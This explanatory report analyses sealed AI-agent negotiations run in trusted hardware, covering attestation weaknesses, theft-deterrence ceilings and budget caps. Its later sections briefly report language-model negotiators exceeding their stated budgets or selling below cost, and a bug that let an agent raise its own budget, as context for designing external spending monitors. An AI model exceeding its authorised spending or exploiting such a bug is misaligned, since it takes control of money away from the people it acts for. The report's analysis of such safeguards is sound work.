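Endorsements were still new in 2026. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's support forum, announced a first version of Intel's tool that could extract the identifiers. AMD has a comparable arrangement, mainly for cloud providers, in which a registered provider's machines sign with a special key. Sakurai's proposal, *TEE Anchor*, lets any organization certify its Intel, AMD or Arm machines and withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. In tests on Intel machines, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. None of these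 schemes protects against a dishonest owner or an intruder in the owner's building.

"Proof of cloud" refers to methods that gather evidence beyond the owner's signature. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that Flashbots describes as combining two roots of trust, the chip maker and the data center operator. The TEE's attestation authenticates a second security component in the server, and the operator certifies that component. This can help even if the hypervisor is malicious, but the second component takes a few hundred milliseconds to respond and has security flaws of its own.

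The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a registry of which chips are in which buildings. Several organizations run it, and adding a machine requires a majority vote. When the Ritual writer examined it in 2026, the only working level of verification relied on people visiting each machine. That would be impractical for thousands of servers, but not for a single valuable negotiation.

What a verifier can learn about custody also depends on the provider. The Ritual writer's comparison from 2026 gives roughly this picture:

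| Provider | Evidence of custody | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nitro) | Amazon signs the attestation itself | No memory encryption, so the customer has to trust Amazon completely |
| Microsoft Azure | Microsoft signs a certificate for the machine | The hardware measures Microsoft's own software layer, which outsiders can't match to its published source code |
| Google Cloud | None for ordinary protected virtual machines | Google signs its startup software but doesn't publish the source code |
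| OVH and OpenMetal | None | An attestation looks the same as one from an attacker's garage |
| Phala Cloud | Witnesses, through Proof of Cloud | The registry is at an early stage |

Google also sells a more restricted service, Confidential Space, for which it does sign the attestation. On its ordinary protected machines, some of the data the host supplies at startup can contain instructions that the customer's system will carry out, and Google doesn't publish signed reference values for that data. A researcher who rebuilds the deal program perfectly would still have to trust Google not to add anything to that data. In practice, all three large providers ask the customer to trust them. They differ mainly in whether the customer can confirm that the machine really belongs to the provider.

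The remaining remedy is to admit only approved operators. After WireTap and TEE.fail, every blockchain network that published a response either already had such controls or added them. The Ritual writer regrets this because it makes those networks less open. Two parties to a confidential sale have no reason to want an open network, so they lose little by agreeing on one named host.

### The BuilderNet test

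Nobody has reported an attack on an actual sealed negotiation. The closest case is BuilderNet, which handles the kind of trading that helped inspire *NDAI Agreements*. Traders send it their orders privately to avoid front-running, but an operator who could read the orders could front-run them too. BuilderNet runs its software in TDX and lets those who supply the orders verify that the operators are using the right version. According to Chuang and colleagues, it processes millions of dollars each month.

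TEE.fail showed how a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. Flashbots replied that the researchers had attacked a non-production copy in a laboratory. On the real network, operators must use approved cloud environments, where they have no physical access to the machines. BuilderNet also checks that an operator's network address is on an approved list, so a forged attestation isn't enough to get in.

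Both accounts appear to be right. The attack defeated the attestation, and the real network had other defenses. Those defenses depend on trusting Flashbots to choose the operators and trusting the cloud providers to guard the buildings, and attestation was supposed to make those kinds of trust unnecessary. The researcher and the company have no equivalent of Flashbots to choose a host for them, so they have to vet the host themselves before the sale.

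### Checklist for the verifying party

Either side can use this list, but it matters most to whoever uploads the secret.

- Find out who owns the machine, who can enter the building and which governments could compel access. Refuse a machine that belongs to the other party or to anyone who could profit from the secret.
- Ask the host for a signed endorsement of the specific machine. Compare its chip identifier with the one in the attestation, and check that the host hasn't withdrawn the endorsement.
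- Update the verification software, then check every signature back to the chip maker's root key.
- Build the deal program from the approved source code and compare the measurements. Ask what the measurement leaves out, including the host's startup software, and confirm that debug mode is off.
- Look up recent security advisories for the exact processor model and require the version that fixes them. Postpone the upload if an important fix isn't available yet, and avoid AMD's EPYC Milan chips, whose reported version may be false.
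- Check that the attestation contains the random number you sent and the program's public key. Encrypt the secret with that key, whatever protection the connection offers.
- If the agents run on a graphics chip, ask for evidence that it is in the same machine, because an attacker can borrow an attestation from another computer.
- Repeat the checks just before the upload and after any restart.
- Compare the value of the secret with what the host's staff could gain by stealing it, and keep the secret out of the machine if it is worth too much.

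## Setting a ceiling on the value entrusted to the hardware

A cloud provider that stole the $500,000 vulnerability report would risk losing far more in business, but it might still steal a secret that was valuable enough. Stephenson and colleagues use this reasoning to derive a formula for the value ceiling Φ, and estimate that trusted hardware could protect a secret worth about $1 billion. The formula follows from its assumptions, but nobody has measured the inputs, and other plausible inputs give a ceiling of a few thousand dollars.

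### Splitting the key among operators

The estimate assumes that the researcher encrypts the report and splits the key into five shares, each held in a different cloud provider's TEE. In this (3, 5) threshold scheme, any three shares can reconstruct the key, but any two reveal nothing about it.

The usual method splits the key using points on a curve. If the key is 7, the researcher might pick the formula 7 + 2x + x², choosing the 2 and the 1 at random, and give each of five operators one of its values at x = 1 to 5 (10, 15, 22, 31 and 42). Three points determine such a curve, so the first three operators can work out the key as 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two operators can't, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through their two points. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainders after division by a prime.

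*CrudiTEE* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of splitting to protect cryptocurrency wallets. It also replaces the shares periodically, so a thief can't combine shares stolen before a replacement with shares stolen after it.

### When theft doesn't pay

Suppose k operators have to cooperate to steal a secret worth ω, and would divide the proceeds equally. With probability p_k someone detects the theft, and each of them loses C in business, fines and reputation. Otherwise each gains ω/k. Theft doesn't pay if

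(1 − p_k) × ω/k ≤ p_k × C.

Solving for ω gives the ceiling:

ω ≤ Φ = k × C × p_k/(1 − p_k).

If a breach by one operator has a probability p of detection, Stephenson and colleagues set the probability for k operators at

p_k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^γ).

The exponent γ describes how conspicuous a conspiracy is. When γ is 1, three operators create three independent chances of detection. When γ is 2, they create nine, because a conspiracy has more people who might talk or make a mistake. As long as p_k is small, Φ is roughly C × p × k^(1+γ). Doubling the penalty therefore doubles the ceiling, but when γ is 2, doubling the number of operators multiplies the ceiling by about eight.

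*NDAI Agreements* misprints this notation in some equations. The main text has p^k (p to the power k) where it needs p_k, which would make three operators harder to catch than one and reduce the billion-dollar estimate to about $2,800. One line of an appendix has the expression for p_k where it needs 1 − p_k, which would raise the estimate to $22.5 billion. The final formulas in both places are right, but the one in the main text assumes that γ is 1.

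The protection the ceiling offers is also easy to overstate. Bottazzi and Park told the language models playing the seller that inventions below the threshold are "fully protected". The formula shows only that an operator who cares about money would expect to lose money by stealing them. It doesn't cover a careless operator or an employee with a grudge.

### The billion-dollar estimate

Stephenson and colleagues assume that three of five providers must collude, that p is 0.005 and that γ is 2. The chance of detection is then 1 − 0.995⁹, or about 4.4 percent.

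They estimate the penalty from a forecast that TEE-based cloud services will bring in $15 billion a year. With a 25 percent profit margin and a 10 percent discount rate, the profits are worth $37.5 billion today. They assume that a detected theft would destroy the whole business, so each of the five providers would lose $7.5 billion. The ceiling comes to about $1.03 billion. They describe their assumptions as "somewhat ad hoc", and the result is very sensitive to them.

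| Change to the estimate | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| None (k = 3, p = 0.005, γ = 2, C = $7.5 billion) | $1.03 billion |
| All five operators must collude | $5 billion |
| A conspiracy is no more conspicuous than separate breaches (γ = 1) | $340 million |
| One operator can steal the secret alone | $38 million |
| Detection is 50 times less likely (p = 0.0001) | $20 million |
| One insider can steal it alone and would lose only $1 million | $5,000 |

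If all five shares are required, an outage at any one provider would block the deal. The value of p is the least well-supported input. Stephenson and colleagues suppose breaches often leave traces in a machine's firmware or logs, but they offer no data for 0.005, and DDRop's memory-reading attack leaves the victim's attestation unchanged. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* is by a Ritual engineer who was once asked whether a decentralized network of TEEs could be trusted with a billion dollars. The engineer answered no, but thinks such networks can become that trustworthy.

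### Thieves other than the provider

The $7.5 billion penalty would fall on a company, but a technician with access to the server racks could steal the secret without the company's approval. If the technician values their job and freedom at $1 million, the ceiling at p = 0.005 is only about $5,000.

Hackers have offered insiders more than that. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike confirmed that an employee had shared screenshots of its internal systems with a hacking group. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, the hackers said they had agreed to pay the insider $25,000 for access to the company's network. Information Age's *CrowdStrike fires insider for working with hackers* reports that CrowdStrike had already fired an insider in October. The case suggests that a security company's chance of catching an insider may be well above 0.5 percent, but insiders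 who aren't caught don't make the news. To deter someone with $1 million at stake from taking $25,000, the chance of getting caught would have to be at least 2.4 percent.

Hosts can also raise k within their own buildings by letting nobody enter the server room alone, so that two technicians would have to collude. If p is 5 percent, this raises the ceiling from about $53,000 for one technician to about $216,000 for two, even with γ at 1.

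Suppliers are harder to deter, because someone who tampers with a machine before delivery may never come under suspicion. In *Confidential computing*, an overview for the European Data Protection Supervisor, Attoresi warns that the technology doesn't generally protect against supply-chain attacks.

A government that can lawfully demand the data faces no penalty, so C and the ceiling are both zero. The provider may face a penalty for refusing. Under its customer agreement, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, may disclose customers' content when a binding government order requires it, and promises to notify them only if the law permits. Splitting the secret among providers in several countries helps if no government can compel enough of them to reconstruct it.

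### Where the agents read the secret

Splitting the key protects the report in storage, but the company's agent has to read the whole report to judge it. If one provider's TEE reassembles the key and runs the agents, that provider can steal the report on its own during the session. The ceiling is then $38 million, however many providers held shares of the key beforehand.

Multiparty computation avoids this by splitting the computation too. It suits the wallets in *CrudiTEE*, where the TEEs can jointly sign a transaction without reassembling the signing key. Running a language model this way is much harder because the machines have to exchange so much data. Stephenson and colleagues mention multiparty computation in the appendix that contains their estimate, but the billion-dollar figure doesn't apply to a deal program that runs in one TEE, as most practical designs would.

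### What an operator would lose

Stephenson and colleagues took their $15 billion figure from Grand View Research's *Confidential Computing Market Size, Share & Trends Analysis Report*. A listing for the report gives the market's size as $5.46 billion in 2023 and its growth rate as 64.1 percent a year until 2030. At that rate, the market would have been nearly $15 billion in 2025 and would reach about $175 billion in 2030.

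Other forecasts vary widely. Attoresi quotes one of $350 billion for 2032, while 360iResearch's *Confidential Computing Market* forecasts $16 billion for the same year. The same calculation gives ceilings of $24 billion and $1.1 billion. These may be too high, because both forecasts cover more than hosting TEEs and a detected theft might not destroy the whole business. If a theft cost the providers a tenth of their future profits, the original estimate would fall to about $100 million.

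Standard contracts add almost nothing to the penalty. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes an AWS clause that limits liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, and another that excludes liability for "the value of your content". If a customer has paid $3,000, the contract can add at most about $15 to a single operator's ceiling at p = 0.005.

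The parties could instead ask the operators for deposits. In *CrudiTEE*, the operator puts down collateral and loses it if it can't show that a user authorized a disputed signature. But a thief who steals a wallet key leaves evidence when spending the money, while someone who copies a vulnerability report may leave none. Deposits are also a very expensive deterrent when detection is unlikely. To protect a $500,000 report at p = 0.005, a single operator would have to deposit $99.5 million. With γ = 2, three operators would have to deposit about $3.6 million each.

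Raising the chance of detection would be cheaper, but operators can pool their shares secretly. *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* describes this as a danger in most uses of secret sharing. One remedy is to pay the conspirators to inform on each other. In *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems*, Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag (2019) have an escrow service reward the informer and take everyone else's deposit, so that each conspirator does best by informing. The informer needs proof, and Dziembowski, Faust and Lizurej designed a form of secret sharing in which any illegal reconstruction can be proved.

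Conspirators can respond by making deposits of their own, which they forfeit if anyone informs. In *Breaking Omertà*, Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) prove that no reward scheme can withstand these deposits if they are large enough, even when informers are anonymous. But they also construct a scheme that forces the conspirators to put up far more than is deposited in the honest system. If three operators must collude and each has deposited $1 million, the conspirators would need to pledge roughly $2 million each to keep one another quiet.

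Zhou and colleagues use rewards against outside hackers too. In their example, a key worth $3 is split into three shares that each cost $0.80 to steal. A thief who steals and sells all three makes a profit of $0.60. A flat reward of $1.41 for reporting any number of stolen shares gives the thief a profit of $0.61 after the first theft, so stopping there is more profitable. The operators can then replace the shares before anyone has the whole key.

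### Several secrets on one machine

The formula compares the penalty with the value of one secret, but a thief who breaks into a machine can take everything on it, so the ceiling should apply to the total value. If a machine holds a hundred deals worth $20 million each, every deal is far below the billion-dollar ceiling, but together they are worth $2 billion. Kelkar and colleagues apply the same principle to operators who insure several customers, requiring deposits that cover the sum of the insured amounts.

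The researcher usually can't find out what else the host is protecting. Renting a whole machine for the session helps against an attack on that machine, but a weakness in the provider's startup software could affect thousands of machines at once. The estimate in *NDAI Agreements* also covers only a single breach, but a thief who escapes detection can come back for later deals.

### Choosing a ceiling

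The buyer and seller can work out a ceiling for their own deal as follows.

1. List everyone who could steal the secret, including the provider, its staff, its suppliers, governments, and anyone the other party could bribe.
2. Estimate what each could earn from it, which may differ from its value to the buyer. The vulnerability report is worth $500,000 to the company, but the researcher's best alternative is $100,000, so a thief might get about that much. Add the value of anything else the same breach would expose.
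3. Count how many people or companies would have to cooperate at the weakest moment, which is usually when the agents read the secret.
4. Estimate p as the chance that someone discovers the theft, traces it to the thief and punishes them. If each step has an even chance of success given the one before, p is 12.5 percent.
5. Estimate what each thief would lose personally, and calculate each ceiling with γ at 1 unless there is good evidence for a higher value.
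6. Compare each thief's likely earnings with their ceiling. Repeat the calculation with p a tenth as large, and don't rely on a ceiling that fails this test without better evidence about detection.

If a lone technician has $1 million at stake and a 5 percent chance of being punished, the ceiling is $53,000, which is too low for the vulnerability report. The two-person rule raises it to $216,000, which is enough. But if the chance of punishment is only 0.5 percent, the ceiling is about $20,000 even with two people, so the researcher should ask the host how it would detect a theft.

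### Secrets above the ceiling

If the secret can be divided cleanly, the seller can disclose just a part worth no more than Φ, as Stephenson and colleagues propose. The vulnerability report can't be divided this way, because any useful part would lead an expert to the flaw.

Stephenson and colleagues also suggest combining the hardware with stronger liability for breaches. The researcher could negotiate a contract that makes the host pay for the full loss. If each operator involved would owe the full value of the secret, C equals ω, and theft is unprofitable when the chance of detection, p_k, is at least 1/(k + 1), which is 50 percent for one operator and 25 percent for three. Liability on this scale therefore does little to deter theft that is hard to detect, although it would compensate the victim if someone can prove the theft.

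The last option is not to use the method. But a secret above the ceiling may still be worth selling this way, because theft becomes profitable above Φ but a thief may not get the opportunity. Suppose a theft would leave the seller with nothing. The researcher can expect $300,000 from a successful sale and $100,000 elsewhere, so the sealed sale is better on average if the chance of theft is below two-thirds. With the price formula in *NDAI Agreements*, the chance of theft must be below (1 − α0)/(1 + α0) for the sale to be better on average. A seller who could earn 80 percent of the value alone (α0 = 0.8) should refuse once the chance of theft exceeds about 11 percent.

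## Setting the budget cap and the acceptance threshold

Even on a machine that nobody can break into, the company's agent might pay $450,000 for a vulnerability report that should cost $300,000, or offer $200,000 and lose the deal. The company can limit overpayment with a budget cap, the most its agent can pay. The researcher can set an acceptance threshold, the lowest payment their agent will accept. Stephenson and colleagues say that these two limits preserve "most of the efficiency gains" when agents make mistakes. In their model, the limits they chose preserve only half of the gains, but a lower threshold would preserve much more.

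### The buyer's payoff with an imprecise agent

As before, the value ω is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the buyer's agent tries to pay the fair price θω. Its actual offer is θω + e, where the error e is equally likely to be anywhere between −E and E. The seller's agent rejects any offer below θω, so every negative error ends the talks.

Half of all errors are negative, and the buyer then gets nothing. The positive errors average E/2. The buyer's average gain from an error-free deal is (1 − θ)/2, so without a cap its expected payoff is

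½ × [(1 − θ)/2 − E/2] = (1 − θ − E)/4.

Now add a cap at θ, the fair price of the most valuable possible secret. When an offer exceeds the cap, the buyer pays θ instead. The gap between the fair price and the cap is θ(1 − ω), which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to θ. A positive error e that is no larger than θ exceeds the gap with probability e/θ, and the buyer then saves e/2 on average, so the expected saving is e²/(2θ). Averaging over all errors, including the negative ones, gives E²/(12θ). For E ≤ θ, the buyer's payoff is therefore

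(1 − θ − E)/4 + E²/(12θ).

If E is larger than θ, some errors exceed every possible gap, and for those the cap saves e − θ/2 on average. The buyer's payoff becomes

(1 − 2θ)/4 + θ²/(12E).

These formulas match the results in *NDAI Agreements*. When θ is 0.6, the uncapped payoff reaches zero at E = 0.4 and the capped payoff reaches zero at E = 0.6, as the paper's graph shows. At E = 2θ, the second formula gives (6 − 11θ)/24, the expression that Stephenson and colleagues derive.

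### How much error the cap can absorb

Stephenson and colleagues also claim that the cap lets the buyer tolerate errors of up to 12/11, slightly more than the value of the best possible secret. But they set the error E equal to 2θ, so they cannot vary it without also varying the seller's share. The 12/11 figure therefore holds only when θ is 6/11, which means the seller could earn only 1/11 of the secret's value alone.

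When α0 is 0.2 or less, the largest error range the buyer can tolerate is (1 + α0)²/(12α0). The buyer can therefore tolerate an error range of 1 only if α0 is about 0.10 or less. The buyer can tolerate much less error when sellers have better outside options.

| Seller's outside option (α0) | Seller's share (θ) | Tolerated error without a cap | Tolerated error with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/11 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.09 |
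| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

"Tolerated" here means only that the buyer expects to do better than with no deal. When α0 is 0.2, a buyer whose agent makes no errors gains 0.20 on average, while one whose agent has an error range of 0.5 gains about 0.01. If preparing to use the TEE costs the buyer 0.02, the tolerated error falls from 0.60 to about 0.42.

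In this model, errors of any size halve the two sides' joint gain over having no TEE, from 0.40 to 0.20. Even as E shrinks towards zero, the buyer's payoff approaches 0.10 rather than 0.20, because half of the offers still fall slightly short and the seller's agent rejects them. The cap returns some of the overpayment to the buyer but doesn't change the joint gain.

The paper's breakdown of the buyer's payoff obscures this. It starts with the error-free payoff, (1 − θ)/2, subtracts 1/2 for lost trades, and adds (θ + 6)/24 for the effect of the cap. The total is correct, but the terms are mislabeled. At θ = 0.6, lost trades can't reduce the buyer's payoff by 0.50, because all the trades together are worth only 0.20 to it. With E at 2θ, the correct breakdown is 0.20, minus 0.10 for lost trades, minus 0.30 for overpayment, plus 0.175 saved by the cap, which gives the same total of −0.025.

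### A lower acceptance threshold

Suppose the best report anyone might offer the company is worth $1 million. The $500,000 report then has ω = 0.5. Its fair price is $300,000, and the researcher's outside option is $100,000. If the company's agent has an error range of $200,000, its offers are spread evenly between $100,000 and $500,000.

If the threshold is the fair price, the researcher's agent rejects half of these offers, and those it accepts average $400,000. The researcher's expected income is $250,000, counting the $100,000 from selling elsewhere when the talks fail, and the company's expected gain is $50,000. If the threshold is the outside option of $100,000, the agent accepts every offer, and the average price is $300,000. The researcher's expected income rises to $300,000 and the company's expected gain to $200,000.

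With errors this large, the company has no reason to tell its agent to aim lower. If the agent aimed at $200,000, a quarter of its offers would be below the $100,000 threshold and fail, and the company's expected gain would drop to $187,500. A more precise agent is a greater risk to the researcher because it can aim lower without its offers failing. With an error range of $50,000, the agent could aim at $150,000 and never fall below the threshold, and the company would expect to gain $350,000.

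In general, the company does best by aiming one error range above the threshold, as long as even its highest offers stay below the report's value. The researcher can therefore set the threshold at the fair price minus the error range, θω − E, so that the fair price is the company's best target and no deal fails. This works when E is at most (1 − θ)ω, which is $200,000 for this report. If the error range is larger, the formula gives a threshold below the outside option, so the researcher should use the outside option as the threshold.

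With E at 0.2 and the buyer's agent still aiming at the fair price, this rule yields a joint gain across all secrets of about 0.38 out of a possible 0.40, compared with 0.20 for the threshold in *NDAI Agreements*. But the researcher needs a reliable estimate of E, because a company that exaggerates its agent's errors will get a lower threshold than it should. The parties can test the agent beforehand to estimate E.

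A stricter threshold would also work better if the program allowed several offers. If each offer has a new, independent error, three attempts at the fair price reduce the share of failed deals from one half to one eighth. But this doesn't help if the agent has misjudged the report, because it will repeat the mistake. Several attempts are risky with a low threshold, since the agent can start with a low offer and raise it until one is accepted. The program should therefore combine a low threshold with one offer, or a strict threshold with several.

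### Paying a little extra

If the researcher insists on the full fair price, the company can instead add a buffer, a fixed amount d on top of its intended payment, so that fewer offers fall short. Stephenson and colleagues calculate that a small buffer helps the company only when θ is below one half. They derive this for E = 2θ, but the same condition holds whenever E is at least θ. Under their bargaining formula, however, θ is above one half for every researcher who could earn anything alone, so by this test a buffer would never help the company.

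The result is different for smaller errors. A small buffer rescues a fraction d/(2E) of the deals, each worth (1 − θ)/2 to the buyer on average. It also raises the price by d in every successful deal below the cap, which is a fraction 1/2 − E/(4θ) of all deals. The buffer therefore helps when

1 − θ − 2E + E²/θ > 0.

At θ = 0.6, this is true for any E below about 0.25. Suppose the company's agent has an error range of $50,000. Without a buffer, the company gains about $88,000 on average across the reports it might be offered. A $50,000 buffer makes every deal succeed and raises that gain to about $153,000.

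A lower threshold would be better for the company, which would then gain about $200,000 on average. The researcher would prefer the buffer, which makes the company pay for its own agent's imprecision.

### Offers above the cap

In *NDAI Agreements*, an offer above the cap is reduced to the cap and the deal goes ahead. But the deal program sketched earlier for the vulnerability sale outputs "no deal" if the agreed price exceeds the budget. This difference matters. The table shows the expected results for the $500,000 report with a $400,000 cap and an error range of $200,000.

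| Acceptance threshold | Offers above the cap | Deals completed | Researcher expects | Company expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | Rejected | 25% | $162,500 | $37,500 |
| $300,000 | Reduced to $400,000 | 50% | $237,500 | $62,500 |
| $100,000 | Rejected | 75% | $212,500 | $187,500 |
| $100,000 | Reduced to $400,000 | 100% | $287,500 | $212,500 |

A cap that rejects high offers can leave the buyer worse off than no cap. With θ at 0.6, E at 0.2 and the strict threshold, the buyer gains 0.050 across all secrets without a cap. A cap at 0.6 raises the gain to 0.056 if it lowers higher offers to 0.6, but cuts it to 0.031 if it rejects them. The rejected offers are mostly for the most valuable secrets, on which the buyer would have profited even after overpaying. The deal program should therefore reduce a high offer to the cap before showing it to the seller's agent.

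The company also should not expect a lower cap to protect it better. Lowering the cap from 0.6 to 0.3 cuts the company's average gain from 0.056 to 0.006, because the researcher refuses to sell any secret with a fair price above 0.3. A company may still want a low cap for bargaining reasons. If the hardware can protect only secrets worth up to Φ, no fair price exceeds θΦ, so the company can set the cap as low as θΦ without blocking a fair offer.

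### Fixed caps and caps tied to the appraisal

The main text of *NDAI Agreements* sets the budget at the secret's value or Φ, whichever is lower, while its appendix uses the fixed cap of θ. These are different protections. The buyer can set a fixed cap before the session, but it doesn't know the secret's value yet, so only the deal program can apply a cap based on the agent's appraisal.

If the appraisal is right and only the payment is wrong, the appraised-value cap is better because the buyer can never pay more than the secret is worth. The buyer's average payoff is (1 − θ − E)/4 + E²/(12(1 − θ)) when E is at most 1 − θ, and (1 − θ)²/(12E) when E is larger. With θ at 0.6 and the strict threshold, the three options compare as follows.

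| Error range (E) | No cap | Fixed cap of 0.6 | Cap at the appraised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.058 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| 0.6 | −0.050 | 0 | 0.022 |
| 1.2 | −0.200 | −0.025 | 0.011 |

A fixed cap protects against deception better than a cap set at the appraised value. Suppose a researcher exaggerates a minor bug worth $50,000, and the company's agent appraises it at $1 million and aims to pay $600,000. A cap at the appraised value allows this payment, and the company loses $550,000. A fixed cap of $400,000 limits the loss to $350,000. Using the lower of the two caps protects against both inflated appraisals and payments above the appraised value.

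With the fixed cap, the buyer can still tolerate a good deal of fraud before it loses money overall. In the model, the buyer gains 0.20 on average from an honest sale with an accurate agent, and loses 0.60 on a worthless secret that the agent mistakes for the best one possible. It would break even if a quarter of the secrets it bought were frauds of this kind.

When a reliable appraisal is available, the program should also calculate the price. Multiplying the appraisal by θ is simple arithmetic, and the parties gain nothing by leaving it to a language model. The only remaining errors are in the appraisal, and only a fraction θ of any such error carries over to the price. If θ is 0.6, misjudging the report's value by $100,000 changes the price by $60,000.

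### Biased agents

Stephenson and colleagues assume that errors average zero, and suggest correcting any bias by adjusting the agent's instructions. If an agent always pays $30,000 too much, for example, the company can tell it to aim $30,000 lower. This works only if the bias is known and stable. A company that measured the bias on small bugs might find that the agent overpays by far more when a bug sounds dramatic, and a seller can choose how dramatic the report sounds.

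A downward bias can be just as harmful when the threshold is strict. Suppose the company's agent has an error range of $50,000 and offers $50,000 too little on average. All its offers are then at or below the fair price, and almost no deal succeeds.

*Optimally constraining a bidder using a simple budget* (Burkett, 2016) studies a company that sends a manager to bid for an asset. The manager knows more about the asset than the company does but values it more, perhaps because controlling it brings personal benefits. The company could cap the bid, pay the manager for bidding less, or impose wasteful paperwork on high bids. Burkett derives the conditions on the company's beliefs under which a simple cap is the best of these contracts. The conditions don't depend on the type of auction.

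In a simple case, the best cap equals the average value to the company of the assets on which the cap restrains the agent. Suppose the winner of an auction pays the next-highest bid, and the agent's valuation t is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, but the asset is worth only 0.8t to the company. The best cap is then 2/3. It restrains the agent when t is above 2/3, where t averages 5/6 and the asset is worth an average of 0.8 × 5/6 = 2/3 to the company. Burkett's result is a better justification for caps on agents that are too eager to buy than the argument from random errors, although it applies to auctions and not directly to a sealed negotiation with one seller.

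### Errors that move together

The effect of the cap also depends on which secrets the agent misjudges. If the error range is 0.4ω, it still averages 0.2, but the largest errors occur on the most valuable secrets, where fair prices are close to the cap. The buyer's payoff with a cap of 0.6 and the strict threshold then rises from 0.056 to 0.065. If the error range is 0.4(1 − ω), the largest errors occur on the least valuable secrets. No offer then exceeds the cap, so the cap has no effect and the payoff is 0.050. Stephenson and colleagues hold that the cap would keep the parties willing to use the TEE even if errors grew with an invention's complexity. This is plausible when the complicated inventions are also the valuable ones, but the cap does little for a complicated invention of modest value.

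The two agents may also make the same mistakes, particularly if both run on the same language model. If both appraise the $500,000 report at $300,000, they will agree on $180,000. The researcher's threshold doesn't prevent this, because the researcher's agent calculates it from the same wrong appraisal. Shared errors keep deals from failing, but neither agent will catch the wrong price. The researcher should add a minimum in dollars that doesn't depend on any appraisal, such as the $100,000 the researcher could get elsewhere.

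A company that buys many reports faces the same danger on a larger scale. Suppose it makes 100 purchases, and the agent could be wrong by up to $20,000 on each. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the total will typically be off by about $115,000. If the agent makes the same error every time, the total will typically be off by about $1.15 million, and could be off by $2 million. No single purchase would look alarming, so the company also needs a limit on the total.

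### Where to enforce the limits

Putting the cap in the agent's instructions is the easiest option but the least reliable. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models haggle over electronics, vehicles and real estate, with the buyer's budget stated in the prompt. Buyers' agents sometimes agreed to prices above their budgets, and sellers' agents sometimes sold below cost. These were models from 2025 and earlier, so the error rates are out of date. But agents with larger budgets also settled more readily, even though they were instructed to get the lowest price. That suggests giving the agent a target price and keeping the cap out of its instructions.

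*Agent Contracts* (2026) distinguishes soft enforcement, in which the agent sees how much of its budget is left, from hard enforcement, in which an outside monitor checks consumption after each action and stops the agent if it has exceeded a limit. Hard enforcement doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation, but it can't interrupt a single model call that goes over the limit. That might be acceptable for a research agent making hundreds of cheap searches, but a deal with a single $300,000 payment needs a check before the money is sent.

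The deal program can enforce the budget cap inside the TEE, and the escrow provides a second barrier. If the company has deposited only $400,000, even a buggy program can't spend more. The payment system is there to protect the payer, so it doesn't back up the researcher's threshold. The researcher therefore has to check that the program's code enforces the threshold, or have the escrow refuse any payment below it.

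Commercial agent payment systems were developing quickly in 2026, and they put the limits in different places. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that lets agents pay without seeing the user's card details and requires the user's approval and a security check for every purchase. Approving each purchase is a sensible safeguard for ordinary shopping, but in a sealed negotiation it would let the company back out after learning that its agent wanted the report. The company therefore has to approve the limits before the talks start.

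*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a mode of AP2, Google's payment protocol, in which the user signs a set of constraints in advance, called an open mandate, and the agent later signs the specific purchase. The provider of the payment credentials checks the purchase against the constraints before it lets the agent pay, and the merchant separately checks what the agent is buying. Deterministic code must perform these checks, even when the organization responsible also uses a language model, because the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker.

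For the vulnerability sale, the company could sign a mandate that names the researcher as the only permitted payee, sets a maximum of $400,000 and expires after two days. A payment above the maximum fails under AP2, so the deal program would still have to reduce any higher offer before requesting payment.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* also shows how easily a cap can go wrong. It defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, but its example gives 100.50. A separate example of a total budget gives 1000.00, which seems to be in dollars. If a company wrote its cap in cents and its software read the number as dollars, the limit would be a hundred times too high. Before a sale, the company should test the cap with a payment that the cap ought to block.

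### Limits on total spending

AP2 has one constraint on the size of a single payment and another on the total across repeated payments. Checking the total requires a running record of earlier payments. Two simultaneous payments can both pass this check, even if together they exceed the limit, when the system doesn't update the record quickly enough. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking what an agent is allowed to do, gives the example of an agent with $5,000 left in its monthly allowance that proposes two $4,000 payments at once. Each is within the remaining allowance, but together they exceed it by $3,000.

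InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) raises this problem about a wallet that the internet company Cloudflare announced in August 2026. The owner can give each agent an allowance, a list of approved merchants and a maximum transaction size. At the time, users could only reserve a name for their wallet, and Cloudflare hadn't said how the allowance would handle simultaneous payments. Cloudflare argues that small allowances give agents more freedom, because people worry less about an agent that controls $10 than about one that controls $1,000. That makes sense for services that cost a few cents each, but a cap high enough to buy a vulnerability report can't be small.

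One solution is to subtract money from the allowance as soon as the agent commits to spending it. Dakota, a payments company, counts scheduled payments against the budget for the period in which they are due, and limits both spending on each payee and the agent's total spending. The escrow in the vulnerability sale already reserves money this way, which is safe but expensive. To negotiate over ten reports at once, the buyer would have to lock up $4 million, even if it expected to buy only five for $300,000 each.

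Agents that hand work to other agents have to divide their budgets. In *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating language-model agents, any allowance given to a second agent comes out of the first agent's budget, so the two can't spend the same money. An early version had a bug that let an agent increase its own budget by giving another agent a negative allowance. The developers fixed this in the next version.

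A company may want to exceed the limit, for instance when a researcher offers information about a flaw that affects all its products. In *Provable Authority*, an agent can propose a $50,000 payment, far above its own limit, which a manager must then approve. The approval covers only that payment and leaves the agent's ordinary limits unchanged. In a sealed sale, the manager would have to approve a higher cap before the session, for the same reason that the manager can't approve each purchase.

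### Spending within the limit but against instructions

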